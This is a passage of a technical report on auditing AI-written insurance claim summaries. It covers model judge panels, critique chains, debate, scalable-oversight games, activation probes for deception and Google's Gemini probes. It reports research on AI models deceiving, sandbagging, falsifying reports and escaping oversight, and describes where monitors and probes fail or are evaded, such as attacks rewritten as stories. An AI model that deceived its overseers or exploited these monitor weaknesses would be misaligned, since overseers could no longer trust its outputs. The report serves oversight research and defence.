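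Referring a doubtful case to another model works less well. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with Jev, a fast classifier that checks texts against written criteria and reports its confidence, by passing its uncertain verdicts to language models. Even with the confidence threshold that gave the best results in hindsight, this improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. The language models also repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors, which would never be referred to them, compared with 50.3% if they had erred independently. The main benefit was lower cost, since the language models were at least 16 times as expensive to run as Jev.

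A panel can gain more from a different kind of evidence. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, combined the votes of a panel of models judging computer code with the results of running tests on it. Replacing one vote can change the outcome only when the majority leads by a single vote, so Shu used the test results only in those cases. Accuracy rose from 82.44% to 85.62%, although the tests settled just 16.2% of the questions. But the test results alone were right 87.60% of the time, so when a program can decide an invariant, the insurer should use the program instead of the panel.

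For invariant C, the different evidence has to come from a person. People can be less accurate than models. In Kelly and colleagues' study, a single person answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final benchmark correctly, while the best model scored 97.8% on the whole benchmark. But people and models found different tasks hard. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, where the models struggled. People's errors are also less alike than models' errors. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many as nine models.

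A claims handler who sees only the summaries the judges disagree on will miss the errors that all the judges share. The insurer should therefore also give the handler a random sample of the summaries that every judge accepted. If 9.1% of those are bad, which is the error rate of Kohli's unanimous verdicts, a sample of 32 has a 95% chance of including at least one bad summary. If only 1% are bad, the handler has to read 299 for the same chance.

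## Checking the checkers

When a judge rejects a summary, it usually gives a reason, such as "the file contains no bill from this garage". The insurer can ask another model whether the reason is correct, which may take much less work than judging the whole summary again. This is recursive verification, in which one model writes, a second criticises, and a third judges the criticism. It has four common forms:

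- In self-checking, a model reviews its own answer and may revise it.
- In a critique of critiques, one model criticises the answers, another criticises the resulting critiques, and the chain can continue.
- In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner.
- In trained verification, a developer trains one model to find faults and another, the meta-verifier, to grade whether those faults are real.

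Wen and colleagues point out that one side has to win a debate, whereas a critic can reject both sides' answers or accept an answer they share.

### What a second check adds

Suppose 10% of the insurer's 10,000 daily summaries are bad. A checking model catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. The insurer then sends every accepted summary to a second model of the same quality.

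| | Bad summaries accepted | Good summaries accepted | Share of accepted summaries that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 200 | 8,550 | 2.3% |
| Two checks with independent errors | 40 | 8,123 | 0.5% |
| Two checks, where the second misses 90% of what the first missed | 180 | 8,123 | 2.2% |

If the models' errors are independent, the second check catches 160 more bad summaries. If the models miss mostly the same bad summaries, as the panel experiments suggest they often do, it catches only 20 more. Either way, it wrongly rejects about 427 more good summaries, so in the second case the insurer loses about 21 good summaries for every extra bad one it catches.

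To find out which case applies, the insurer has to measure how often the second model catches the bad summaries that the first one missed. Testing each model separately would not show this, because each catches 80% of all bad summaries in either case.

### When checking is easier than producing

Every form of recursive verification assumes that checking something is easier than producing it. This is clearly true of some tasks. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 1,717 takes some searching, but checking that 17 × 101 = 1,717 takes one multiplication. For other tasks, checking saves less work. A checker can confirm a payment by looking at one bill, but to confirm that a summary leaves out nothing important, it has to read the whole claim file, which is much of the work of writing the summary.

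Wen and colleagues tested the assumption on 32 graduates, using 64 exam questions in each of five subjects. Some people answered the questions directly. Others saw two of these answers, criticised them and gave their own answer. A third group also saw two critiques and criticised those critiques. A critique of critiques uses the work of five people, and the majority votes in the table took about the same total effort.

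| Subject | One person's answer | Vote on answers | Vote on critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Civil-service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |

The critique of critiques did much better than one person working alone, but much of that gain came from the extra effort. Its lead over a vote on critiques was at most four percentage points, or fewer than three questions out of 64. The work got quicker in most subjects. In Chinese reading, the average time fell from 17.8 minutes for an answer to 10.3 minutes for a critique of critiques.

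People could also improve on a model that outperformed them. On harder mathematics questions, they scored 43.8% alone, while the model Qwen2.5-72B scored 63.3%. People who read two of the model's answers scored 68.8%, and those who also read two of its critiques scored 70.3%. With another level of critiques, the score fell to 65.6%.

This test left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. The exclusion makes the method look more effective than it would be in use, because a critic that sees only wrong answers has no correct one to compare them with.

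Wen and colleagues had models criticise their own answers. On questions that were hard for Qwen2.5-14B, the model answered correctly 55.5% of the time after seeing one right and one wrong answer, but 1.1% after seeing two wrong ones. Two further levels of criticism barely changed these figures. After seeing two wrong answers, Gemma2 9B answered correctly 13.6% of the time at the first level of criticism and 2.7% at the third. These models mostly chose between existing answers and rarely found a new one.

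### Training a model to check its own work

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that asking a model to look again at its reasoning did not reliably improve it. Wen and colleagues got partly similar results with models from 2024.

Training has since changed this, at least in mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes proofs in ordinary language. An earlier version of the model had the familiar weakness. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even if a separate verifier could easily find flaws. The team trained this weakness out in several steps:

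1. Mathematicians graded a set of proofs 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatal errors.
2. A verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict its grade. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the mathematicians' grade.
3. This reward had a loophole, because a verifier could give a bad proof the right grade while inventing the faults. Mathematicians therefore graded the verifier's analyses too, and a meta-verifier learned to predict those grades.
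4. The team multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that invented faults no longer paid.
5. The proof-writing model then learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it, and the verifier graded both.

In the last step, the proof counted for 0.76 of the reward and the assessment for 0.24. A model that wrote a worthless proof earned 0.24 if it described the faults accurately and nothing if it called the proof perfect.

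Adding the meta-verifier raised the average quality score of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's grades remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier both rewarded the verifier and measured the quality of its analyses, so part of the improvement may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly.

A meta-verifier is also limited to reviewing the faults that the verifier reports, so it can remove false alarms but can't find flaws that the verifier overlooks. Shao and colleagues deal with missed flaws by running the verifier many times. If one run has a 5% chance of noticing a particular flaw, 64 independent runs have a 96% chance of noticing it at least once. More runs don't help if the verifier can't recognise the flaw at all.

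Shao and colleagues used this approach to label new training data. A proof received a low grade if enough analyses reported faults that the meta-verifier confirmed, and full marks if no analysis found a valid fault. They sent the remaining proofs to experts or left them out. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced all human labelling, and they report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

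For the hardest problems, the model began with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and used the reported faults to write better versions. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 analyses, up to a limit of 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem fully, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

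These results show that a model can learn to check its own work well, but they come from a subject where experts largely agree on what counts as a fault. Producing them also took thousands of analyses per problem. The insurer could copy the training method by having claims handlers grade both summaries and criticisms of summaries. It would still have to test whether the trained verifier misses the same omissions as the model that writes the summaries.

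### When the checker is weaker

The verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* was about as capable as the model it checked. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study what happens when a weaker model oversees a stronger one that is trying to get past it. They had models play four games against each other:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden opponent.
- In Debate, a judge has to find the right answer after two models have argued opposite sides.
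- In Backdoor Code, an overseer looks for a hidden fault that another model has added to a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer.

Each model received separate Elo ratings, like those of chess players, for overseeing and for evading oversight. Two players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points lower than their opponent wins about one game in 11.

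More capable models were better judges in Debate, while the debaters' ability to mislead the judge stayed about the same. This held on three of the four sets of questions, but on the fourth the judges hardly improved. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the attackers more than the overseers, mainly because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models.

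Engels and colleagues also calculate whether a chain of overseers can close a large gap in ability. A trusted model first oversees a slightly stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the second model becomes trusted and oversees a third, and so on up to the target model. The probability that the whole chain works is the product of the probabilities for each step.

For example, suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an evader of equal general ability, and skill in both roles rises point for point with ability. The target is 800 points more able than the first trusted model. If that model oversees the target directly, it is effectively 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each overseer is effectively 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time, so all four succeed 33% of the time. Dividing the gap into five equal steps makes each step easier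 but adds another chance to fail, and the overall success rate falls slightly.

Engels and colleagues applied their theory to the games they had measured, with a target 400 points stronger than the first overseer. They estimated a success rate of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Even Debate would be a poor safeguard on its own at that rate, and the rates fall further for stronger targets.

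The games are much simpler than real oversight, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Debate also assumes that the two sides really oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues note that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. Among other experiments on debate, Wen and colleagues cite two with promising results and a broader one by Kenton and colleagues that found limited benefits.

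### Judging research proposals

Checking is harder when experts disagree about the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair of proposals, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two at least two points apart.

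In the test, a model predicts which proposal that researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, scoring 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Other researchers would have agreed with the label on an estimated 77% of pairs. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Sarah Wang reports a rerun with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

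Extra thinking helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting. Baig and colleagues also found that swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs with different questions, so better instructions or training might close much of the gap with people.

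The human standard is uncertain too. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. The 77% figure applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one proposal seemed clearly better. The initial schedule allowed only about six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

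Models do better when an experiment can settle the question. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce failures public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model also beat human experts at designing experiments with measurable outcomes. The expert score for each task was the best of at least two people's attempts, a fairly high standard.

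In both cases, a measurement replaced the judge, so models could produce successful research while struggling to predict which proposals experts would prefer. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but they don't support the assumption that a model that can do good research must also be good at judging it.

### The regress argument

Each score in *TASTE* depends on treating one researcher's preference as the right answer. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) argues that this problem affects every attempt to measure a model judge's accuracy. To know how often the judge is right, the insurer needs correct verdicts to compare it with. If those verdicts come from a test that misses some errors, the insurer must either improve the test, which is the problem it wanted the judge to solve, or find "a stronger judge that faces the same problem one level up".

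Kadaboina's experiment with code shows how this can distort a measurement. It used reference solutions to 100 programming problems and a copy of each with a deliberately added bug. Three Claude models reviewed every program and voted. On problems from the HumanEval collection, they caught all the bugs and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the reference solutions. On problems from the MBPP collection, they caught 96.7% of the bugs but wrongly flagged 41.7% of the reference solutions.

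The same judges appeared to have a false-alarm rate eight times as high on MBPP. Kadaboina examined the flagged solutions and found that some contained real defects the official tests had missed, so those flags were not false alarms. This may not explain the whole difference. Kadaboina reviewed these cases alone and also chose the judges' prompt using some of the same problems, which could have favoured one collection.

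Kadaboina concludes that any system in which one model judges another has the same regress problem, and that bringing in outside evidence only moves the problem up a level. This is too strong for the insurer's purposes, because the insurer needs to know roughly how many bad summaries get through, not to have a perfect judge for every summary. It can estimate that number with a slow, expensive check used occasionally. The regress stops there if the insurer has good reason to trust that check.

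### Ending the chain in a program

A program can end the chain of checkers without relying on another model's opinion. Kadaboina proposes that each claim an AI system makes carry a record of its source and how to check it. If a summary states that a garage charged $385, a program fetches the bill and compares the amounts. If the summary quotes a policy, the program checks that the quoted words appear in the document and that the document's hash has not changed. An auditor can repeat both checks later and get the same result.

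The proposal also covers inferences and comparisons with earlier cases. A program can check these if they follow a fixed rule, such as a formula for eligibility. If a model has to judge them, the record only lets an auditor repeat the judgement, and the result may differ.

Formal proof checkers belong in the same category, since they can settle any condition that someone has written precisely enough. This reply to the regress is convincing within that limit, but it does not help decide whether the condition is the right one, which was the main difficulty in *SWE-Proof*.

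### Ending the chain in human labels

For questions that a program cannot decide, the insurer can have claims handlers label a random sample. Suppose a handler reads 300 summaries that passed both checks in the earlier example. If the checks err independently, about one or two of the 300 will be bad. If they mostly miss the same errors, about six or seven will be. The sample therefore gives the insurer a good idea of whether the second check is worth its cost, though not always a clear answer. If the handler finds seven bad summaries, the true rate is probably between 1% and 5%.

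The insurer can also add errors to good summaries and count how many the second check catches of those the first check missed. It knows the right verdict because it created the errors. However, planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. The judges in Kadaboina's experiment caught nearly all the planted bugs, but all of those bugs made a program fail its tests. The judges might do worse on bugs that the tests miss.

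Human labels can be used to improve a judge as well as measure it. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, who assessed ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Leading models used as judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. A much smaller model with 14 billion parameters, trained on the ratings, did up to 27% better than the leading models and was about as consistent as human peer reviewers.

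That model can still only learn the scientists' opinions, and those may be wrong about which ideas will work. The quality of human labels depends on whether people can determine the right answer. A handler with enough time can usually find out whether a claim file supports a date or a payment. A researcher who reads a proposal for a few minutes has much less information, as the 53% agreement in *TASTE* shows. For proposals, discussion and careful selection produce more consistent labels, but they also leave out many of the difficult cases.

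### Ending the chain in small questions

Another option is to break a judgement into questions that are easy to settle. Meta-verification does this by asking whether a claimed fault in a proof is real, not whether the whole proof is correct. Shao and colleagues found that checking a claimed fault was easier than finding one, and that models learned to do it from fewer examples.

The insurer could require the model to cite a line in the claim file for every statement. A program would check whether each cited line exists, and a model or handler would then answer a question such as "does this line give 3 May as the date of the theft?" This would turn invariant C into short comparisons, and a handler could quickly review any that seem doubtful.

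If a summary contains 20 statements and the checker judges each one correctly 98% of the time, it judges all 20 correctly only about 67% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. The insurer therefore needs to measure the checker's accuracy on whole summaries as well as on single statements.

Omissions are harder to catch, because the summary contains no statement to check. If the model leaves out the claimant's reason for filing late, the checker may answer every small question correctly and still accept the summary. To find such errors, a handler can read the files for a few randomly chosen claims before seeing their summaries, and list the facts each summary should contain. Each fact on the list then becomes another small question.

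## Reading a model's internal activations

The summary and the claim file are not enough to settle invariant D, which concerns what the model internally represents as false. An activation probe might settle it, but unlike a test query, it needs access to the model's activations.

### Building a probe

The insurer would build a probe in six steps:

1. Collect examples and label each one good or bad. For invariant C, these are summaries with and without an unsupported statement.
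2. Run the model over each example and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activations.
4. Run the probe on ordinary summaries, and set the threshold so that handlers can review all the alarms.
5. Test the probe on examples unlike the training set, such as another type of claim or another kind of error.
6. Once the probe is in use, label a random sample of summaries every month to see whether its error rates have drifted.

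The classifier is usually a logistic regression. If h is the list of activations, the estimated probability that the example is bad is

σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here w contains one coefficient for each activation, w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its coefficient, and b is a constant. With activations of 2 and −1, coefficients of 0.8 and 0.5, and b = −0.6, w·h + b = 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 62%.

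Training finds the w and b that give the correct labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty for large coefficients. A model with 7 billion parameters may produce about 4,000 activations per token at each layer, so without the penalty, a classifier trained on only a few hundred examples could fit chance patterns in the training set.

A probe can also run while the model is generating a reply. In *Undercurrent* (2026), a system that does this, the serving software starts a fresh copy of the probe for each request and passes it the activations from chosen tokens. The probe can then let the reply continue, flag it or stop it.

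Drift can come from the claims or from the model. A storm may bring in thousands of flood claims when the training set contained mostly thefts. If the host updates the weights, the activations change, so the insurer has to retest the probe and probably retrain it, even if the summaries look the same. A sudden change in the share of summaries flagged is a useful early warning because detecting it requires no labels.

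### Which invariants a probe can address

A probe can address invariant D and part of C. It can flag a summary that probably contains an unsupported statement, but its score doesn't show which line of the claim file contradicts the statement, so someone still has to check the file.

For C, the activations can come from any model that reads the file and the summary, but for D they have to come from the model that wrote the summary. The insurer's model has open weights, so the insurer can run the host's text through its own copy and record the activations. Those activations come from the model the host promised to use, so the insurer needs separate evidence that the host used it.

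### Unsupported statements

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, tested a probe on a task close to invariant C. They gave a model a source text followed by a continuation, and recorded the activations at the final full stop. In the news examples, the continuations were summaries written by another model, some faithful and some with an invented detail. In the constructed stories, some endings contradicted something earlier, for example by sending a bald character for a haircut.

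They report the results as F1 scores. F1 combines the catch rate with precision, the share of flagged examples that really are bad:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate).

If a probe catches 90 of 100 bad summaries and also flags 30 good ones, its precision is 75%, its catch rate is 90%, and its F1 is 0.82, where 1 is a perfect score.

The probe reached an F1 of 0.98 on news summaries but only 0.70 on the constructed contradictions when it used activations from Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. A score of 0.70 is poor, because flagging every story would score 0.67 if half of them contained a contradiction. A simple measure of how many words in the ending are new scored 0.66. The probe scored 0.84 on the contradictions when it used activations from the larger Gemma-2-27B.

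On news articles, the word measure came within about 15 points of the probe, which makes the probe's result there less impressive. An invented detail often brings in words that are not in the source, while a contradiction can reuse the source's words. A probe trained on one collection of news articles also worked well on another, but both contained the same kind of invented detail.

Many of the insurer's errors would resemble the contradictions. For example, a summary might attribute one garage's payment to another, using only names and amounts from the file. The insurer should therefore test a probe on errors its handlers have found in real summaries before relying on the probe's score on news articles.

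### Deceptive statements

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked models to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then trained probes to tell the arguments apart. Accuracy was near chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters and 70–80% for larger ones. The highest accuracies, above 90%, came from models with extra training in reasoning. The probes worked best about two thirds of the way through the layers.

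These models argued for a wrong answer because someone had told them to. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that this may not capture true deception. A customer is more concerned about a model that misleads people without being told to.

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested whether probes trained on instructed deception could detect spontaneous deception. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026), they trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tried them in scenarios such as insider trading, where the model deceived people without being told to.

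Luikham used Llama-3.1-70B to test whether probes trained on instructed deception also detect spontaneous deception, and the reverse. In the instructed cases, the prompt told the model to deceive, while in the spontaneous cases it only gave the model an incentive. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on deceptive replies and on honest ones. The best probe trained on instructed deception scored 89% on spontaneous deception, compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous examples. Transfer from spontaneous to instructed deception scored 98%.

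The probe transferred much less well when it also had to identify the type of deception. After training on instructed examples, it correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. This suggests the insurer should train on spontaneous examples if it can find enough of them.

### New kinds of deception

A probe may do well on one test because it has learned the topic or wording of the examples. For instance, linear probes can confuse lying with negation because "the sky is not blue" may produce activations similar to those for "the sky is green". The error appears when the test examples differ from the training set.

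In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other kinds of deception. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on four kinds of lie in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. The table gives the AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Deception in the test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Confirming a false account of an insider trade | 0.874 |
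| Llama-3.1-8B | Reporting on an insider trade | 0.706 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Deliberately doing badly on a test | 0.606 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.84 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | Giving wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.31 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | Denying that it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.13 |

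The first three rows come from Yoo and Skapars and the rest from Moustafa and colleagues, who used a logistic probe at the deeper of two layers. The probe's AUC averaged 0.47 across the four kinds of lie and both layers. The AUC of 0.13 is worse than guessing because the probe usually gave lies a lower score than honest replies. Reversing the scores would help with that kind of lie but would ruin the results on the first of the four.

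Moustafa and colleagues then trained a new probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half, which gave an average AUC of 0.93. The activations therefore contained information that separated the lies from the honest replies, but the original probe had learned the wrong pattern. Some of that score may come from quirks of each test set.

One reply to this objection is to look for patterns that do transfer. Yoo and Skapars broke the training activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which they vary most. A language model read the examples at both ends of each component and judged whether the contrast between them would apply in other settings. A probe that used only the 19 components judged most general raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.881 for reports on insider trades, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 for deliberate failure. The method used no labelled examples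 of the new deception, but it has been tried on only one model and one training set.

More complicated classifiers helped less. Moustafa and colleagues tested one designed to separate truth from negation, which averaged 0.48. Reading the activations after asking the model whether its last response was deceptive averaged 0.41, although Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found this method almost perfect in their own test.

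Another way to test a probe is to change the activations along its direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Luikham did this with the scenarios in which Llama had spontaneously made something up. Pushing the activations against a direction derived from instructed fabrication made 97% of the replies honest, compared with 35% for random directions. This is evidence that the direction affects deception and does not just reflect the wording. However, there were few scenarios, and the tokens that gave the best directions for changing behaviour were not the best for detecting deception.

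Training a model against a probe can also make the probe uninformative.

### Google's probes for Gemini

At least one large commercial service already uses probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Google drew on their findings for the probes it deployed. These probes screen prompts rather than replies, but they show some of the practical difficulties the insurer would face.

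A probe that works on short texts can fail on long ones. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks inside very long prompts. Averaging can also make a probe miss a false statement in a summary. If the statement takes up 10 of 300 tokens, and those tokens score 0.9 while the rest score 0.1, the average is only 0.13.

Taking the highest token score solves this problem but can cause too many false alarms, because a long text has more tokens that could score high by chance. One probe that did this caught every long attack but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests averages the scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. They trained it only on short texts because training a probe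 on long ones cost 22 times as much.

They chose the threshold by minimising a weighted average of the error rates. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and even a low false-alarm rate would affect many innocent users. The insurer would choose different weights, because a handler can clear a false alarm in a few minutes, while a missed error may cost a claimant thousands.

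The probe's error rate was slightly higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a checker, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run because it uses activations the model has already produced. Google's researchers also combined the two methods, accepting the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sending the rest to Flash. Sending 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

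Deliberate evasion remains a problem. When another model rewrote the attacks as parts of a story, the probe missed 42% of them, and Flash missed 21%.

### Deciding which examples are deceptive

A probe for invariant D needs training examples in which the model represented its own statement as false. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need for strategic deception, which means trying to create a false belief to achieve a goal.

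A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a reflexive response to the name, without any aim of misleading her. In other experiments the model plays a deceptive character, and it is unclear whether it is trying to deceive anyone or just following instructions. A prompt can also change what the model represents as true, so a statement that contradicts its usual answer may be honest in that conversation.

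Smith and colleagues discuss five workarounds for these problems and consider them valuable but insufficient on their own. One, which Invariant D already uses, is to look for statements that the model believes are false, whatever its motive. This still requires determining what the model believes. Another is to take labels from the model's written reasoning. They consider this sound for the models of 2025 but expect it to become less reliable if later models reason without writing it out.

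Researchers can also train models to deceive, or collect cases that occur in ordinary use, but they still have to determine what the model believed and why it acted as it did. The remaining option is to train a detector on simple cases and hope it works on harder ones, but the AUCs in the table give little reason to rely on that.

For D, the insurer could put a forged bill in a claim file and ask the model in a separate conversation whether the bill is genuine. If the model answers that it is forged but calls it genuine in a summary, the insurer has a plausible example of a knowing falsehood. The example is uncertain because the summary instructions may have changed what the model represents as true.

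A model's actions are easier to label. In *AgentDecept*, a report counts as falsified if the record of the agent's actions contradicts it. The benchmark's probe detected Gemini's falsified reports with an AUC of 0.979, but it used the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which had read the transcripts. The probe can therefore help find false reports but can't show what Gemini represented as true, so it is better evidence for checks like C than for D.

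### Comparing a probe with the model's confidence

A simpler check may work better than a probe. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, asked seven models 500 trivia questions and tried to predict which answers were wrong. They compared probes with a confidence score calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer.

Confidence did better than the probe for every model with at least 410 million parameters. For the largest, Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC was 0.752 for confidence and 0.671 for the probe. Confidence also requires no labelled examples or training, and an insurer that re-runs summaries to check invariant A already has the probabilities needed to calculate it.

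A probe can give a signal before the model writes anything. For Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the activations at the end of the question had an AUC of 0.630. A service could use such a signal to send difficult requests to a better model. In two of the seven models, the signal was significantly stronger before the answer began than at the last position tested, but only one of these results remained significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

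There may be no early signal of deception. A probe that Luikham trained on the last token of the prompt detected spontaneous deception with a balanced accuracy of only 53%.

The trivia test also had no source text or incentive to mislead, so it does not settle which method is better for C or D. A model may confidently write a sentence that it internally represents as false. The insurer should still compare any probe with the confidence score on its own files, because a probe that does no better is not worth training and maintaining.

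### When bad summaries are rare

Suppose only 10 of the insurer's 10,000 daily summaries are bad. A probe that catches 95% of bad summaries and has a false-alarm rate of 1% flags 9.5 of the bad ones and 99.9 of the 9,990 good ones. Fewer than 9% of the roughly 109 flagged summaries are bad.

A high F1 in a balanced test can hide this problem. A probe that correctly classifies 98% of both good and bad examples has an F1 of 0.98 when half the examples are bad. If only 10 of 10,000 summaries are bad, the same probe catches nearly all of them but also flags about 200 good ones, so its F1 falls to 0.09.

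The assumed error rates may also be optimistic. The *AgentDecept* probe caught 18.9% of falsified runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. With that performance, the insurer would find about two of its ten bad summaries each day, along with 100 false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe caught all 37 falsified runs. The insurer might then find all ten bad summaries, but the handlers would have to read about 510 summaries a day.

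These false-alarm rates are for a single turn, and an agent's run in *AgentDecept* averages 16 turns. If false alarms occur independently, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs. This is less of a problem for the insurer, because the model writes each summary in one turn.

The probe with a 95% catch rate would still save the handlers a lot of work. They would find nine or ten bad summaries a day by reading the 109 it flags, compared with about one every nine days if they read 109 chosen at random each day.

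For invariant C, the insurer could also ask a language model to compare the flagged summaries with their files, much as Google's researchers combined a probe with Flash. If that model correctly judges 90% of both the good and the bad summaries, about 19 remain for the handlers, and nearly half of those are bad. This assumes the model's mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. The comparison is less useful for D, which can't be settled from the file.

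### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only the property labeled in its training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method developed at Anthropic. One model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for making the reconstruction close to the original, so the description has to preserve information about the activation.

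The method requires no labels for deception or any other property. Anthropic used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The method's training does not directly reward accurate or readable descriptions of activations, so a description can be misleading. Anthropic therefore checked its findings with other methods.

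*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work with nearer-term uses. One reason is that models now do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

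Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released versions for popular open models, so the insurer could use one to help investigate summaries that a probe has flagged. A handler would still need to check any suspicion against the claim file.

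## Combining the checks in one audit

No single method can verify all four of the insurer's invariants. The table compares the methods and lists their costs for one summary of about 4,096 tokens, including the prompt, unless it gives another unit.

| Method | Question | Access needed | Whom to trust | Cost | Typical failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program check | Does the output obey a fixed rule? | The output, and the claim file for some rules | Whoever wrote the rule | Almost nothing | An error the rule does not cover |
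| Proof of inference | Did the committed model produce this output? | A host that serves an integer version | The verifying program and the source of the commitment | 6.4 cents with Sable | A mistake by the promised model |
| Hardware attestation | Did the approved software produce it? | A host with suitable chips and reviewable code | Chip manufacturers, whoever controls the building, the code's reviewer | 1–3% more computing if well configured | A hidden instruction the reviewer overlooked |
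| Re-running with a shared seed | Would the named model have chosen these tokens? | Weights, prompt, seed and a GPU | Nobody outside the insurer | About two seconds of GPU time | A small edit, or compression on a few replies |
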